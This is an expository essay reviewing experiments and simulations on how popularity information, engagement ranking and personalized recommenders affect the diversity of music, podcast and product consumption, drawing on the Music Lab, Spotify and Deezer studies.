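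Influence from acquaintances can instead broaden what people listen to. *Wide Social Influence and the Emergence of the Unexpected* (Arvidsson, Hedström and Keuschnigg, 2025) identifies a mechanism by which influence between peers on Spotify does this, so that collective outcomes no longer follow from people's initial tastes. A friend may like quite different music, whereas an algorithm matches users because they like the same music.

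The extreme case also leaves out choice. Ranking affects which songs people come across, but they can skip the first one, search for another or turn the music off. Engineers also don't always want popularity to carry over into recommendations. In their field, "conformity bias" means that other people's opinions pull a user's ratings away from the user's true preferences (*Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, 2020). Some systems estimate this pull from the number, average and distribution of earlier ratings to separate it from the user's own taste.

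### The Music Lab

The best-known experiment on how much popularity information changes people's choices is the Music Lab. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs, rate them and download them for free. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. The researchers had screened out bands that already had many fans, and neither a college radio DJ nor the teen site's music editor recognized any of the remaining bands.

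The site put a fifth of the visitors in an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where visitors also saw how many earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. Because the worlds had the same songs and similar visitors, the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, each world listed its most downloaded songs first.

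Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equally many downloads and approaches 1 when one song has them all. In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports Gini coefficients of 0.28 to 0.42 in the worlds with random order and 0.45 to 0.56 in those with sorted lists, compared with 0.19 for the independent group in the second experiment. When songs were in random order, about 20% of visitors played the most downloaded song and 7% played a song of average popularity. With sorted lists, the figures were almost 50% and 5%.

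Success also became less predictable. On average, a song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. The songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly elsewhere, and its least favorite songs rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Popularity counts therefore concentrated downloads within each world while making the worlds differ from one another. If all the visitors had shared one chart, only one set of hits would have emerged.

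The Music Lab tested popularity information, not personalized ranking. Everyone in a world saw the same counts, and no software predicted what a particular visitor would like. The second experiment also changed two things at once, because visitors to the worlds saw both the counts and a sorted list. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a later experiment by Hogg and Lerman, an item's position had twice the effect of social influence. Some apparent conformity in a sorted list may therefore just be people starting at the top.

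Epstein and colleagues also describe a reanalysis by Krumme and others, who found that the counts influenced which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. The totals from the second experiment fit this fairly well, since 40% of plays in the worlds led to a download, compared with 38% in the independent group.

Researchers disagree about how large the effect is. Acerbi calls it relatively limited, given that the songs were unknown and downloads were free, so visitors had little reason to resist the crowd. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and many more products. The number of products seems to matter. Antenore and others found no effect of social influence in a laboratory experiment with ten songs, and Epstein and colleagues attribute this to participants being able to try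 them all. Nobody can try everything on a streaming service, so the 48-song result is probably the better guide.

### False hits and hybrid animals

Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted version with 2,930 people who were older, more often male and more international than the earlier visitors. The new participants listened to twice as many songs and had different favorites. Downloads in their two worlds were about as unequal as before, but the hits changed more. An acoustic ballad called "Life's Mystery" had been in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, and it came fifth and sixth in the new ones.

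*Leading the Herd astray* reports a further experiment, with 12,207 participants, in which Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking so that the least popular song appeared most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the best songs tended to recover in the long run, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. Acerbi describes a similar asymmetry on a discussion website, where Muchnik and others gave random comments an artificial first vote. A positive vote attracted more positive votes, while users largely compensated for a negative one.

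Epstein and colleagues replicated the Music Lab experiment with AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals, such as a cross between a hammerhead shark and a macaw. In eight of sixteen worlds, participants saw how many votes each animal had, and animals with more votes appeared larger. These cues raised the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, by about 0.08 and made success less predictable. Every list, with or without vote counts, put the animals with the most votes first, so position alone can't explain the difference.

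The animals in the worlds with visible votes were also more diverse. The team measured ten traits, such as whether an animal had eyes or lived underwater, and calculated the entropy of these traits among all animals with at least one vote. Many worlds without visible votes settled on dog-like animals with heads and eyes. Several worlds with visible votes favored underwater creatures with no eyes, nose or head. Diversity and inequality could rise together because the entropy measured the range of animals that got any votes, while the Gini coefficient measured how unevenly the votes were distributed. The increase in diversity is less certain than the increase in inequality, since only 549 people voted, or about 34 per world, and the team had to replace its planned diversity measure because of the small sample.

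### PRIME information

People are also biased to learn from prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional information, which Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues (2023) call PRIME information in *Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks*. Brady explains in Scientific American's *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other* why these biases were once useful. Prestigious people tended to be successful, so their behavior was worth copying, and noticing who broke moral norms helped a community maintain cooperation.

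PRIME information also attracts clicks and replies, so ranking by predicted engagement will tend to show people more of it. In Brady's account, this makes the cues less reliable, because people can fake prestige online and a feed full of outrage makes outrage look more common than it is. Brady and colleagues call the problem "functional misalignment" because social learning supports cooperation and problem-solving, while the algorithms are built to increase engagement.

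This can change a culture only if ranking amplifies PRIME information, people misjudge their group as a result, and they act on that misjudgment. There is good evidence for amplification. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that Twitter's engagement ranking showed users more emotionally charged posts hostile to the other side than a chronological feed did.

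*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* tested all three steps on a simulated platform, in four studies with 7,295 participants. Engagement ranking made in-group, moral and emotional political posts more prominent, and participants overestimated how normal it was to post such content. This misperception partly explained their intention to post more of it. A "bridging" algorithm reduced such posts but led people to underestimate how common some of them were.

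Brady's team then ran a field experiment with 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky over eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that an engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. People with the engagement feed also underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. But their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. Measured behavior therefore does not yet match the intentions in the simulation, although eight weeks may be too short for habits to change.

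These experiments tested moral, emotional, and in-group or intergroup content, but not prestige. It is still unknown whether engagement ranking makes people copy prestigious users more than they otherwise would.

Engagement ranking can also make a minority view look like the majority's, so that people who conform help spread it. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports experiments in which people with more extreme views engaged more actively and so contributed disproportionately to what counted as popular. Suppose 10 of 100 users hold an extreme view and react to 30% of the posts they agree with, while the other 90 react to 2%. The 10 then supply about 63% of the reactions. A newcomer who treats reactions as a sample of opinion, and conforms with a strength of f = 2, adopts the extreme view with a probability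 of 74%. If the newcomer could see everyone's opinion, that probability would be about 1%.

### Can software that adds nothing increase variety?

Brinkmann and colleagues claim that recommenders alter the selection and transmission of culture without adding variation. This claim is part of their wider account of "machine culture", meaning culture that machines mediate or generate. Other machines do add variation. For example, AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, introduced moves that human players later adopted.

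Recommenders that steer people towards rare items are a good test of the claim about recommenders. *The reinforcing influence of recommendations on global diversification* (2011) compares popularity lists and collaborative filtering with two methods from physics, mass diffusion and heat conduction. The two physics methods treat a hit differently, as a small example shows. A listener has played only song S. Two other people have played S. One of them has also played a hit, and the other has played both the hit and a rare song. Ten more people have played only the hit.

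In mass diffusion, S starts with one unit, which is split equally among the three people who played it. Each person's third is then split equally among all the songs they have played. The hit gets 0.28 and the rare song 0.11. Heat conduction uses averages. S starts at 1 and the other songs at 0, each person gets the average of the songs they have played, and each song then gets the average of its listeners. The hit falls to 0.07 because ten of its twelve listeners have never played S, while the rare song gets 0.33 and ranks first. According to the 2011 paper, a tuned combination of the two methods improves both the accuracy and the diversity of recommendations.

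*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a simulation by Hazrati and Ricci, based on Amazon data, in which a recommender favoring less popular items increased the diversity of Kindle sales. In other simulations in the survey, recommenders concentrated consumption, especially as they learned from choices they had already influenced.

Even recommenders that favor rare items don't create new songs or books, so Brinkmann and colleagues' claim holds in the narrow sense. But the variety in circulation also depends on how many variants disappear. A streaming catalogue keeps songs that nobody plays, and a recommender can bring one back into circulation, which anti-conformist copying can't do.

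What people see can also change what they make. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had 1,008 participants choose a small black-and-white drawing from the latest 12 in a market, change up to 24 of its 256 pixels, and add the result to the market for the next person. They ran 128 separate markets for 60 rounds and told participants to try to get their drawings chosen. In half the markets, participants could see how often others had built on each drawing.

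Those markets became less diverse on all the team's three measures, and the Gini rose from 0.61 to 0.69. Participants who saw the counts had 16% lower odds of turning a drawing into something fundamentally different and 18% higher odds of extending a pattern already in it. Independent raters judged the drawings less attractive and less creative for most of the experiment, though the gap had shrunk or perhaps reversed by the end.

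The fall in diversity contrasts with the result for hybrid animals, possibly because every new drawing had to start from an existing one, so the descendants of popular drawings filled the market. In the animal experiment, software kept generating new animals regardless of how people voted. Gautheron and colleagues tested visible counts rather than a recommender, but their result suggests that a system can reduce the supply of new variants without making or removing any itself.

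## Can a recommender's feedback loop narrow what people consume?

People in the drawing experiment could see what had already succeeded. A recommender can pass on past popularity without showing anyone a count. It learns from clicks and plays, many of which happened only because an earlier version of the software put the item near the top. The cycle repeats when engineers retrain the model on the new clicks.

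### Thirty missing listeners

The loop can begin with a sensible precaution. Suppose a platform has shown a well-known song to 1,000 people, of whom 300 liked it, and an obscure song to ten people, of whom four liked it. The raw rates are 30% and 40%, but a rate from ten people means little. A cautious engineer might therefore score each song as

(likes + 2) / (showings + 20)

which assumes that a song appeals to 10% of people until there is enough data to show otherwise. The well-known song scores 302/1,020 = 0.296 and the obscure one 6/30 = 0.20.

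If the platform shows only the top-scoring song, the next 1,000 listeners all get the well-known one. About 300 like it, and after retraining its score is 602/2,020 = 0.298. The obscure song still has ten showings and a score of 0.20. If it really does appeal to 40% of people, another 30 showings would probably put it ahead, since 18/60 = 0.30, but it never gets them. Because the platform's predictions for the well-known song are almost perfect, a routine accuracy check on the songs it shows would not reveal the problem.

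Popularity bias becomes a feedback loop when an obscure song with little data gets a lower score, so the platform recommends it to fewer people and collects even less data about it. The loop breaks if people find the song through a friend or a search, or if the platform tests it on a few listeners. Software that can learn more from limited data also weakens the loop, as seems to have happened at Netflix.

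### Two urns and fifty shoppers

In the 2000s, many people expected online recommendations to lead shoppers away from hits and towards niche products. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, argued that common designs could do the opposite. Their simplest model has two products, white and black, and a group of shoppers with similar tastes. Without a recommender, each shopper buys white with probability p. The store recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and shoppers accept the recommendation with probability r. The chance that the next shopper buys white is then

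p(1 − r) + r, if white has sold more

p(1 − r), if black has sold more

With p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, white ends up with 85% of sales if it gets ahead and stays there, and with 35% if black does. Fleder and Hosanagar calculate that white wins about 73% of the time. Averaged over both outcomes, the winner has about 80% of sales, compared with 70% for white without a recommender. Neither product disappears, because half the shoppers still follow their own taste.

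Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 shoppers and 50 products as points on a map, where shoppers prefer products close to them. At first, each shopper knows only some of the products. A recommendation permanently makes the shopper aware of a product and, on that occasion, more likely to buy it. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with each of several designs and measured the inequality of sales with the Gini coefficient.

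| What the store recommends | Gini of sales |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 |
| The product with the lowest sales | 0.45 |
| The product with median sales | 0.61 |
| What similar shoppers buy, with a penalty for overall popularity | 0.74 |
| What similar shoppers buy | 0.81 |
| The best seller | 0.81 |
| A list of the five best sellers | 0.85 |

Personalized recommendations concentrated sales as much as recommending the best seller to everyone did. Many shoppers ignored the best seller because it didn't suit them, but they accepted the local favorites that the personalized system offered.

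The effect on individuals depended on the recommender's design. With the popularity penalty, the average shopper bought 1.83 different products instead of 1.67, even though total sales became slightly more concentrated. Shoppers were discovering products new to them but already bought by others. Without the penalty, shoppers knew of more products than before (6.33 instead of 5.98) but bought fewer (1.47 instead of 1.67).

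When recommendations strongly influenced shoppers, the store sold more, but shoppers bought products further from their own tastes. A company that looked only at sales would have counted this as an improvement.

### Clicks that the software caused

A click may mean that someone likes an item, or just that the item was at the top of the page. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) studied what happens when a platform ignores the difference. They simulated 100 users with fixed tastes who each chose one item per round. The users multiplied each item's appeal by its rank to the power −0.8, so an item in tenth place had to be 6.3 times as appealing as the top item to be chosen over it.

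The team measured how alike users became with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two users had both consumed divided by the number that at least one of them had consumed. Two users with ten items each, five of them in common, have an index of 5/15 = 0.33. People with similar tastes should consume some of the same items, so the team used a baseline of an ideal recommender with exact information about how much each user would enjoy each item.

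When the platform trained its model only once, similar users' choices at first overlapped slightly more than under the ideal recommender, but the difference faded. When it retrained in every round, the overlap rose above the ideal level and kept growing, with no matching gain in enjoyment. This happened with every design except random recommendations. The users who lost the most enjoyment compared with the ideal were generally those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbor's.

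Fleder and Hosanagar left out software that matches items by their content, such as genre or author, because it doesn't rely on sales history. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, this kind of software also made users more alike than the ideal did. The software had accurate descriptions of the items, but it learned each user's tastes from clicks that its own rankings had influenced. It spread consumption more evenly over items than collaborative filtering did, although the two made users about equally similar to their neighbors.

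### The diversity paradox

Researchers call it the "diversity paradox" when individual consumption widens but collective consumption narrows. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in simulations based on Amazon purchases. Four months later, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) argued that the wider individual consumption was an illusion.

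The newer simulation starts from real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of Last.fm, a service that logs what people listen to. The Amazon data cover 1,448 items, which seem to be kinds of product, since they include "coffee" and "electrical outlet". The Last.fm data cover 9,254 artists. The team trained eight recommenders on the early months of data, then simulated two years of choices, retraining the recommenders every month.

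The adoption rate is the probability that a simulated person takes an item from the recommender's list of 20 instead of choosing independently. The team tried rates from 0 to 1. When choosing independently, people picked from a set of 40% globally popular items, 40% items they had often chosen before and 20% items new to them.

At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates spread their listening more evenly across artists. On Amazon the effect was weaker and depended on the algorithm. But over time, individual consumption became steadily less even at every adoption rate.

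An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Over two years, the Gini coefficient of a typical person's listening rises from 0.4 to 0.6 at a low adoption rate and from 0.3 to 0.5 at a high one. Listening becomes less even in both groups, but people who rely more on the recommender still end with more even listening.

Barlacchi and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the increase in individual diversity "illusory". The comparison at the end isolates the effect of following recommendations because it changes only the adoption rate. The decline over time also occurred when the adoption rate was zero and nobody followed the recommender, so much of it must come from the rule for independent choices, which favors hits and old favorites. People may well get stuck in their habits in real life, but the simulation doesn't show that the recommender causes the decline.

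Another problem with the measure of individual diversity is that it covers only the items a person has consumed at least once. Someone who plays two artists five times each has a Gini of 0, which counts as perfectly diverse. Someone who plays one artist ten times and nine others once each has a Gini of 0.43 and counts as less diverse, despite having heard five times as many artists. For one of the algorithms on Last.fm, Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the more even listening to people dividing their time differently among artists they already knew.

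### Why the algorithms differed

The results for collective diversity depended on the algorithm and the market. On Amazon, purchases generally became more concentrated as adoption rose. Under the SpectralCF algorithm, the Gini coefficient for all purchases rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. The average overlap between customers' purchases more than doubled under SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2. ItemKNN, an older method that suggests items that tend to occur together with a person's past purchases, changed concentration much less and also directed purchases to less popular items.

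A likely explanation is that some algorithms recommended far fewer items than others even before the simulated loop began. In the team's earlier accuracy tests on the Amazon data, SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR recommended only 2%, 4% and 7% of the catalogue, while the other five algorithms recommended between 39% and 71%. An item that is never recommended can gain customers only through their independent choices, so these three algorithms were more likely to concentrate demand from the start. Accuracy doesn't explain the split, because SGL, one of the most accurate algorithms on Amazon, recommended the largest part of the catalogue.

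On Last.fm, the overlap between users rose by at most 15%, and ItemKNN slightly reduced it. The top artists gained almost no new listeners, and their extra plays came mostly from existing listeners. SpectralCF, which reduced variety the most on Amazon, recommended 57% of the Last.fm catalogue in the early tests and left the number of listeners per artist almost unchanged. The same algorithm can therefore affect variety differently depending on the data it was trained on.

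Concentration also grew more slowly over time in both markets. These loops seemed to be approaching a stable level of inequality, whereas the conformity rule ends with a single variant.

### Mainstream and niche users

An average over all users can hide opposite changes in different groups. Anwar and colleagues simulated how recommenders affect the diversity of what each user consumes and how much consumption differs between users. In their model, 1,000 users each consume one new item per round for 100 rounds. An item's value to a user is its quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's taste, and users have only rough estimates of both. Recommenders give them more information, such as how many people have consumed the item.

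Three recommenders used past consumption, and two of them gave extra weight to the choices of similar users. Compared with no recommender, all three greatly reduced diversity between users but barely changed the average diversity of what each user consumed. Most users had tastes near the middle of the genre line, so items there got the most plays and the strongest recommendations. Users with niche tastes moved towards the middle and consumed a wider range of genres as a result. Mainstream users consumed a narrower range because the recommender kept suggesting hits close to their existing tastes. These two changes roughly canceled out in the average.

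A niche user in this model might therefore feel that the recommender had broadened what they consume, and could point to a more varied history as proof, even though users overall would have become somewhat more alike.

Anwar and colleagues also tested recommenders with perfect information. When users learned each item's true genre, they stayed close to their own tastes, so individuals consumed a narrower range but differed more from one another. When they learned only each item's true quality, they went further from their tastes for good items, so individuals consumed a wider range but differed less from one another. Learning both had much the same effect as learning the genre alone. Well-informed people may therefore choose a narrower range than people who are guessing, and some of the variety without recommenders comes from people picking things they turn out not to like. This is a reason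 to be careful about using "no recommender" as a baseline. Using Chaney and colleagues' ideal recommender as the baseline avoids this problem, but no real platform can observe what it would recommend.

### Tastes that grow and go stale

In the simulations by Fleder and Hosanagar, Chaney and colleagues, and Anwar and colleagues, users had fixed tastes, yet many people come to love music they disliked at first. Samsun Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* describes a model in which exposure changes taste. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed in 1988 that experience with a good increases later enjoyment of it. Knight adds that too much exposure makes the good stale, so enjoyment rises with familiarity and then falls.

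The invented numbers below show why this is hard for a platform that ranks by engagement. They describe a listener who is tired of one style and has never heard another.

| Play | Enjoyment, new style | Enjoyment, overplayed style | Total so far, new | Total so far, overplayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 21 | 17 |

The new style is the better choice over four plays, but the overplayed style is ahead after one, two and three. Knight considers two kinds of curator, human or algorithmic, that would stay with the overplayed style. The first understands how familiarity works but doesn't plan far enough ahead. Platforms usually test changes for weeks or months, while the taste for a genre can take years to develop, so the test ends before the new style comes out ahead.

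The other curator treats engagement as a measure of fixed quality. It concludes from the 2 that the new style is bad and never returns to it. It also learns to predict a 4 for the overplayed style and gets a 4 every time. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium, because the predictions are correct as long as the curator keeps making the same choices. The obscure song in the earlier example lacked data, and ten times as many listeners would have solved the problem. Here, even a million first-time listeners would confirm the low score, because each would have heard the style only once.

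In *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, Dolan (2026) reports that this curator's rate of exploration eventually falls to zero. It can also end up "straddling" two poor options, playing a good item until people are sick of it and a mediocre one just often enough to confirm that it is mediocre. It then doesn't discover that people would enjoy the good item again after a break.

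Knight found that a less accurate curator can make listeners better off in the long run. Random errors give overplayed music a rest and unfamiliar music some exposure. Too many errors make listeners worse off, because the curator loses useful information about what they like. According to Dolan, Knight checked his proofs with 1,000 simulated trials, and the benefit of some errors was clearer with three or more items than with two.

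In the table, a single accidental play of the new style only lowers the listener's enjoyment (2 instead of 5). Familiarity builds up only after errors favor the same style several times, which is unlikely if the errors are purely random and the catalogue has thousands of styles. This doesn't refute Knight's result, but it suggests that noise works best when there are few alternatives or when the errors are persistent, like one DJ's odd enthusiasms.

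Knight's main real-world example is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and took about two decades to become the best-selling genre in America. He argues that an algorithm that controlled all music discovery in 1978 would have recommended it to fans of disco and funk, measured low engagement and stopped recommending it. That is plausible, but radio programmers were also reluctant to play hip-hop for years, and it survived because people heard it elsewhere. The example therefore supports a warning about relying on any single gatekeeper more than a warning about algorithms in particular. Di Matteo and Sacco (2026), in *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, argue that existing models of cultural consumption don't explain how exposure, social influence, gatekeepers and algorithms interact. Judging the hip-hop example would require accounting for all four.

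### Which assumptions do the work?

Small changes to these models can weaken or reverse the narrowing. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, when recommendations only made shoppers aware of a product, the Gini rose by about 1.4% with the standard design and fell by about 1.4% with the popularity penalty. Sales became more concentrated as recommendations became more persuasive.

People's appetite for novelty also protects variety, but only if the software responds to it. Fleder and Hosanagar gave some shoppers a strong dislike of repeating recent purchases. With the popularity penalty, the Gini coefficient then fell by 0.03, because these shoppers ignored the familiar hits and accepted the less common suggestions. Without the penalty, it still rose by 0.05, because the software had little to offer except past hits.

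Whether the standard recommender narrows consumption also depends on the baseline. It raises the Gini from 0.72 to 0.81 if shoppers would otherwise have chosen on their own, but lowers it from 0.85 to 0.81 if they would have used a list of the five best sellers. The best-seller baseline may be closer to history for some products, since record shops had charts and bookshops had best-seller tables.

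The size of the catalogue may also matter. Convergence was strong in Anwar and colleagues' model, which ends with about one item for every two users, and in the Amazon data, which have 1.4 items per user. It was weak in the Last.fm data, which have 25 artists per user. People with little to choose from will overlap more whatever the software does, but these three cases differ in many other ways, so they can't establish that catalogue size affects convergence.

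None of these models can show how large the effect is on a real service, because that depends on quantities the modelers had to choose, such as how much people favor the top of a list. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* cites earlier work in which changing only the behavioral rule significantly changed the predictions about diversity. Using real data only partly solves the problem. Amazon was already recommending products to the customers in the 2018–2020 records, so even the simulated people who ignore recommendations start from habits that recommendations may have shaped. Chaney and colleagues warn of the same problem when researchers test new algorithms on old platform data, because such tests favor algorithms similar to the one that produced the data.

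The models also leave out any effect of recommendations on what creators make. Anwar et al. and Chaney et al. add new items in every round, but those items don't depend on what the recommender promoted earlier.

Researchers can give similar users on a real platform different recommenders and compare what they consume, which lets them measure effects they would have to assume in a simulation. They can't easily measure slow changes in taste this way. If Knight is right that appreciation takes years to develop, a two-month experiment that finds no narrowing is weak evidence about effects over a decade, and wider listening in the first weeks could fade once people get bored.

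## Did personalized recommendations narrow what people listen to?

From April 18 to May 2, 2019, Spotify gave similar users different podcast recommendations and recorded what they played. Holtz and colleagues analyzed the results for 852,937 premium subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. Each of them had a shelf of ten suggestions, labeled "Podcasts to Try", near the top of the app's home page. About half got the ten podcasts most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country. For the rest, a neural network used their music listening and demographic details to choose ten podcasts it predicted they would follow.

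### Ten podcasts on a shelf

| | Popular picks | Personalized picks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who played a podcast | 4.8% | 6.5% | +36.33% |
| Podcasts played per user | 0.077 | 0.099 | +28.90% |
| Individual entropy, people who played a podcast | 0.620 | 0.549 | −11.51% |
| Individual entropy, all users | 0.047 | 0.057 | +21.16% |
| Between-user diversity | 0.710 | 0.753 | +5.96% |
| Gini of plays, top 1,000 podcasts | 0.692 | 0.642 | −7% |

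Personalization increased listening a lot. Among people who played something, it narrowed the average person's mix of categories and made listeners differ more from one another. Aggregate diversity also rose, because total plays became more evenly spread over podcasts. This pattern is closer to Pariser's filter bubble than to homogenization.

The narrowing and the growing differences between users are partly the same change, because the between-user measure tends to rise when individuals narrow their listening. It compares each person's mix of categories with the average mix, and someone who plays only comedy is further from that average than someone who plays a little of everything.

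The 11.51% fall isn't a clean estimate of personalization's effect because it covers only people who played a podcast, and personalization changed who those people were. Out of every 1,000 users, about 48 played something with the popular picks and about 65 with the personalized ones. If the extra 17 people each tried one show in one category, their entropy would be 0, and the average would fall from 0.62 to 0.46 even if the other 48 played exactly what they would have played anyway. The average over all users also mixes in the change in who listened, because people who play nothing have an entropy of 0 too. That average rose by 21.16%, mainly because more people started listening.

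Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast with either shelf. They used each user's age, gender and account age to predict who these people were, and found a fall of 11.29%. This suggests that the new listeners don't explain the narrowing, but the estimate depends on those three facts capturing the relevant differences between people, and they may miss some, such as how curious someone is.

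The measure also depends heavily on how creators tagged their shows, because people played so few of them. Dividing the averages in the table gives only about one and a half podcasts for each person who played any. *World's Best Parents* had four category tags, so a person who played only that show had an entropy of 1.39, compared with 0 for a person who played only a show with one tag. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall came from people choosing shows with fewer tags.

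Some of the effect carried over to other parts of the app. Among people who played podcasts from the home page, the entropy of those plays was 17.70% lower with personalized recommendations. For plays that began elsewhere, such as in search, entropy was 3.31% lower.

The differences shrank quickly after the experiment, which Holtz and colleagues take as a sign that a company can correct course. Spotify briefly removed the shelf, then gave everyone the personalized version in late May. The weeks after that are poor evidence for their conclusion, because both groups had the same kind of recommendations.

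The experiment didn't test a feedback loop either, because Spotify never updated the ten suggestions and hid the shelf once a person had played or followed any podcast. The result is about how people first tried podcasts, and it may not apply to someone who has played thousands of songs.

### Specialists and generalists

The largest study of this question in music is observational. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) analyzed about 70 billion plays by over 100 million premium users during four weeks of July 2019. Entropy over titles ignores how similar songs are, so they needed a measure that treats two Beatles songs as more alike than a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

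They used an embedding that Spotify had trained on more than 850 million playlists. It gives each song a list of 40 numbers, and songs that often appear in the same playlists get similar lists. A user's center, μ, is the average of these lists, weighted by how often the user played each song. The generalist-specialist score, or GS-score, is then

GS = Σ wⱼ cos(sⱼ, μ) / Σ wⱼ

where sⱼ is the list for song j and wⱼ is the number of times the user played it. The cosine is 1 if the song points in the same direction as the user's center and 0 if the two are unrelated. A high score means a specialist, whose songs are close together, and a low score means a generalist.

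Someone who plays only songs that point in the same direction scores 1. Someone who splits their plays equally between two unrelated songs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), has a center of (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.71. An equal split among four unrelated songs scores 0.5, which is about where the scores of active Spotify users centered. Someone who plays one of two unrelated songs 90% of the time scores 0.91, so occasional plays from another genre barely lower the score.

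Anderson and colleagues separately scored the diversity of each user's "organic" listening, such as through searches and personal collections, and "programmed" listening, such as through personalized playlists and radio stations generated from a song. Programmed listening was less diverse for the vast majority of users. Users whose listening became more diverse between July 2018 and July 2019 also tended to shift from programmed listening towards their own playlists.

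These are associations, and Anderson and colleagues give two explanations for the first. Recommendations may narrow what people listen to, or people may use them when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want something different. For example, someone who starts a radio station from a bossa nova song is asking for bossa nova. The change over time is also ambiguous, since someone who becomes more curious about music may start making playlists as a result.

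Comparing the two kinds of listening also doesn't show how varied a person's overall listening would have been without recommendations. Someone whose own collection is all folk might also listen to an all-techno station. The station is as narrow as the collection, but the person's overall listening is much broader than either one.

Individual users' diversity scores were fairly stable. The correlation between users' scores one month apart was 0.72, and a year apart it was still 0.56. This suggests that diversity is partly a personal trait, and it makes large changes within a year that differed between users less likely. The correlations can't rule out a gradual narrowing that affected everyone equally, because they depend only on how users compare with one another.

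### The week and the year

Generalists were also more likely to stay on Spotify and to become subscribers. Among the least active premium users, specialists left over the following year at a rate 30 percentage points above average, compared with 5 points for generalists. Among the most active users of the free version, extreme generalists became subscribers at a rate 38 points above average, compared with 3 points for extreme specialists. Broad listening may keep people on the service, or people who love music may both listen broadly and stay.

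Anderson and colleagues also ran a randomized test on 540,000 users of Spotify's free version who played its "All Out" playlists, each devoted to one decade. For one week, software ordered the songs by overall popularity, by similarity to the user's taste, or by a prediction of whether the user would finish the song. Ranking by similarity increased plays by 10% among generalists and 26% among specialists, compared with ranking by popularity. The prediction model added only another 1% to 2%, though it also reduced skips among specialists by nearly 10%.

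This test measured plays and skips, not diversity, so it can't show that similarity ranking narrowed anyone's listening. Similar songs did better with both groups, so a company that looked only at this one week of data would choose them, even if broader listening keeps people subscribed for years.

### Software, editors and search bars

Anderson and colleagues' "programmed" category includes charts and playlists made by human editors, so it doesn't isolate personalized recommendations. In *Follow the guides*, Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021) separated recommendations made by software from those made by editors on Deezer, a French streaming service. They analyzed about 51 million plays by 8,639 paying subscribers in France during 2019 and divided the subscribers into four groups by how they reached their songs. The boundaries between the groups are somewhat arbitrary, since users didn't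 fall into clear clusters.

| Kind of listener | Share of users | Plays chosen by user | Plays chosen by software | Plays chosen by editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 11% | 36% | 58% | 6% |
| Editorial | 8% | 55% | 7% | 38% |
| Organic | 19% | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Very organic | 62% | 94% | 2% | 4% |

The figures for plays describe a typical member of each group. Most subscribers hardly used recommendations, so even a strong effect on those who relied on them would have changed the total only modestly.

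Software tended to choose less popular artists than editors did. The 73 most-played artists received a quarter of all plays. Villermet and colleagues' figures imply that these artists received about 16% of the plays chosen by software, 26% of those chosen by users and 31% of those chosen by editors. Software leaned towards less popular artists even for listeners who chose most of their music themselves, who otherwise played the biggest stars more than most people did. This comparison therefore didn't show the popularity bias that appears in many simulations.

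Villermet and colleagues also measured "dispersion", the number of different songs a person played divided by their total plays. Very organic listeners repeated songs the most at any given level of activity. Each group tended to repeat songs in its main way of listening and explore in the others. Algorithmic listeners repeated more of what the software chose, while very organic listeners used the software to hear a wider range. Villermet and colleagues therefore reject a single answer for all users and prefer the term "filter niches" to "filter bubbles".

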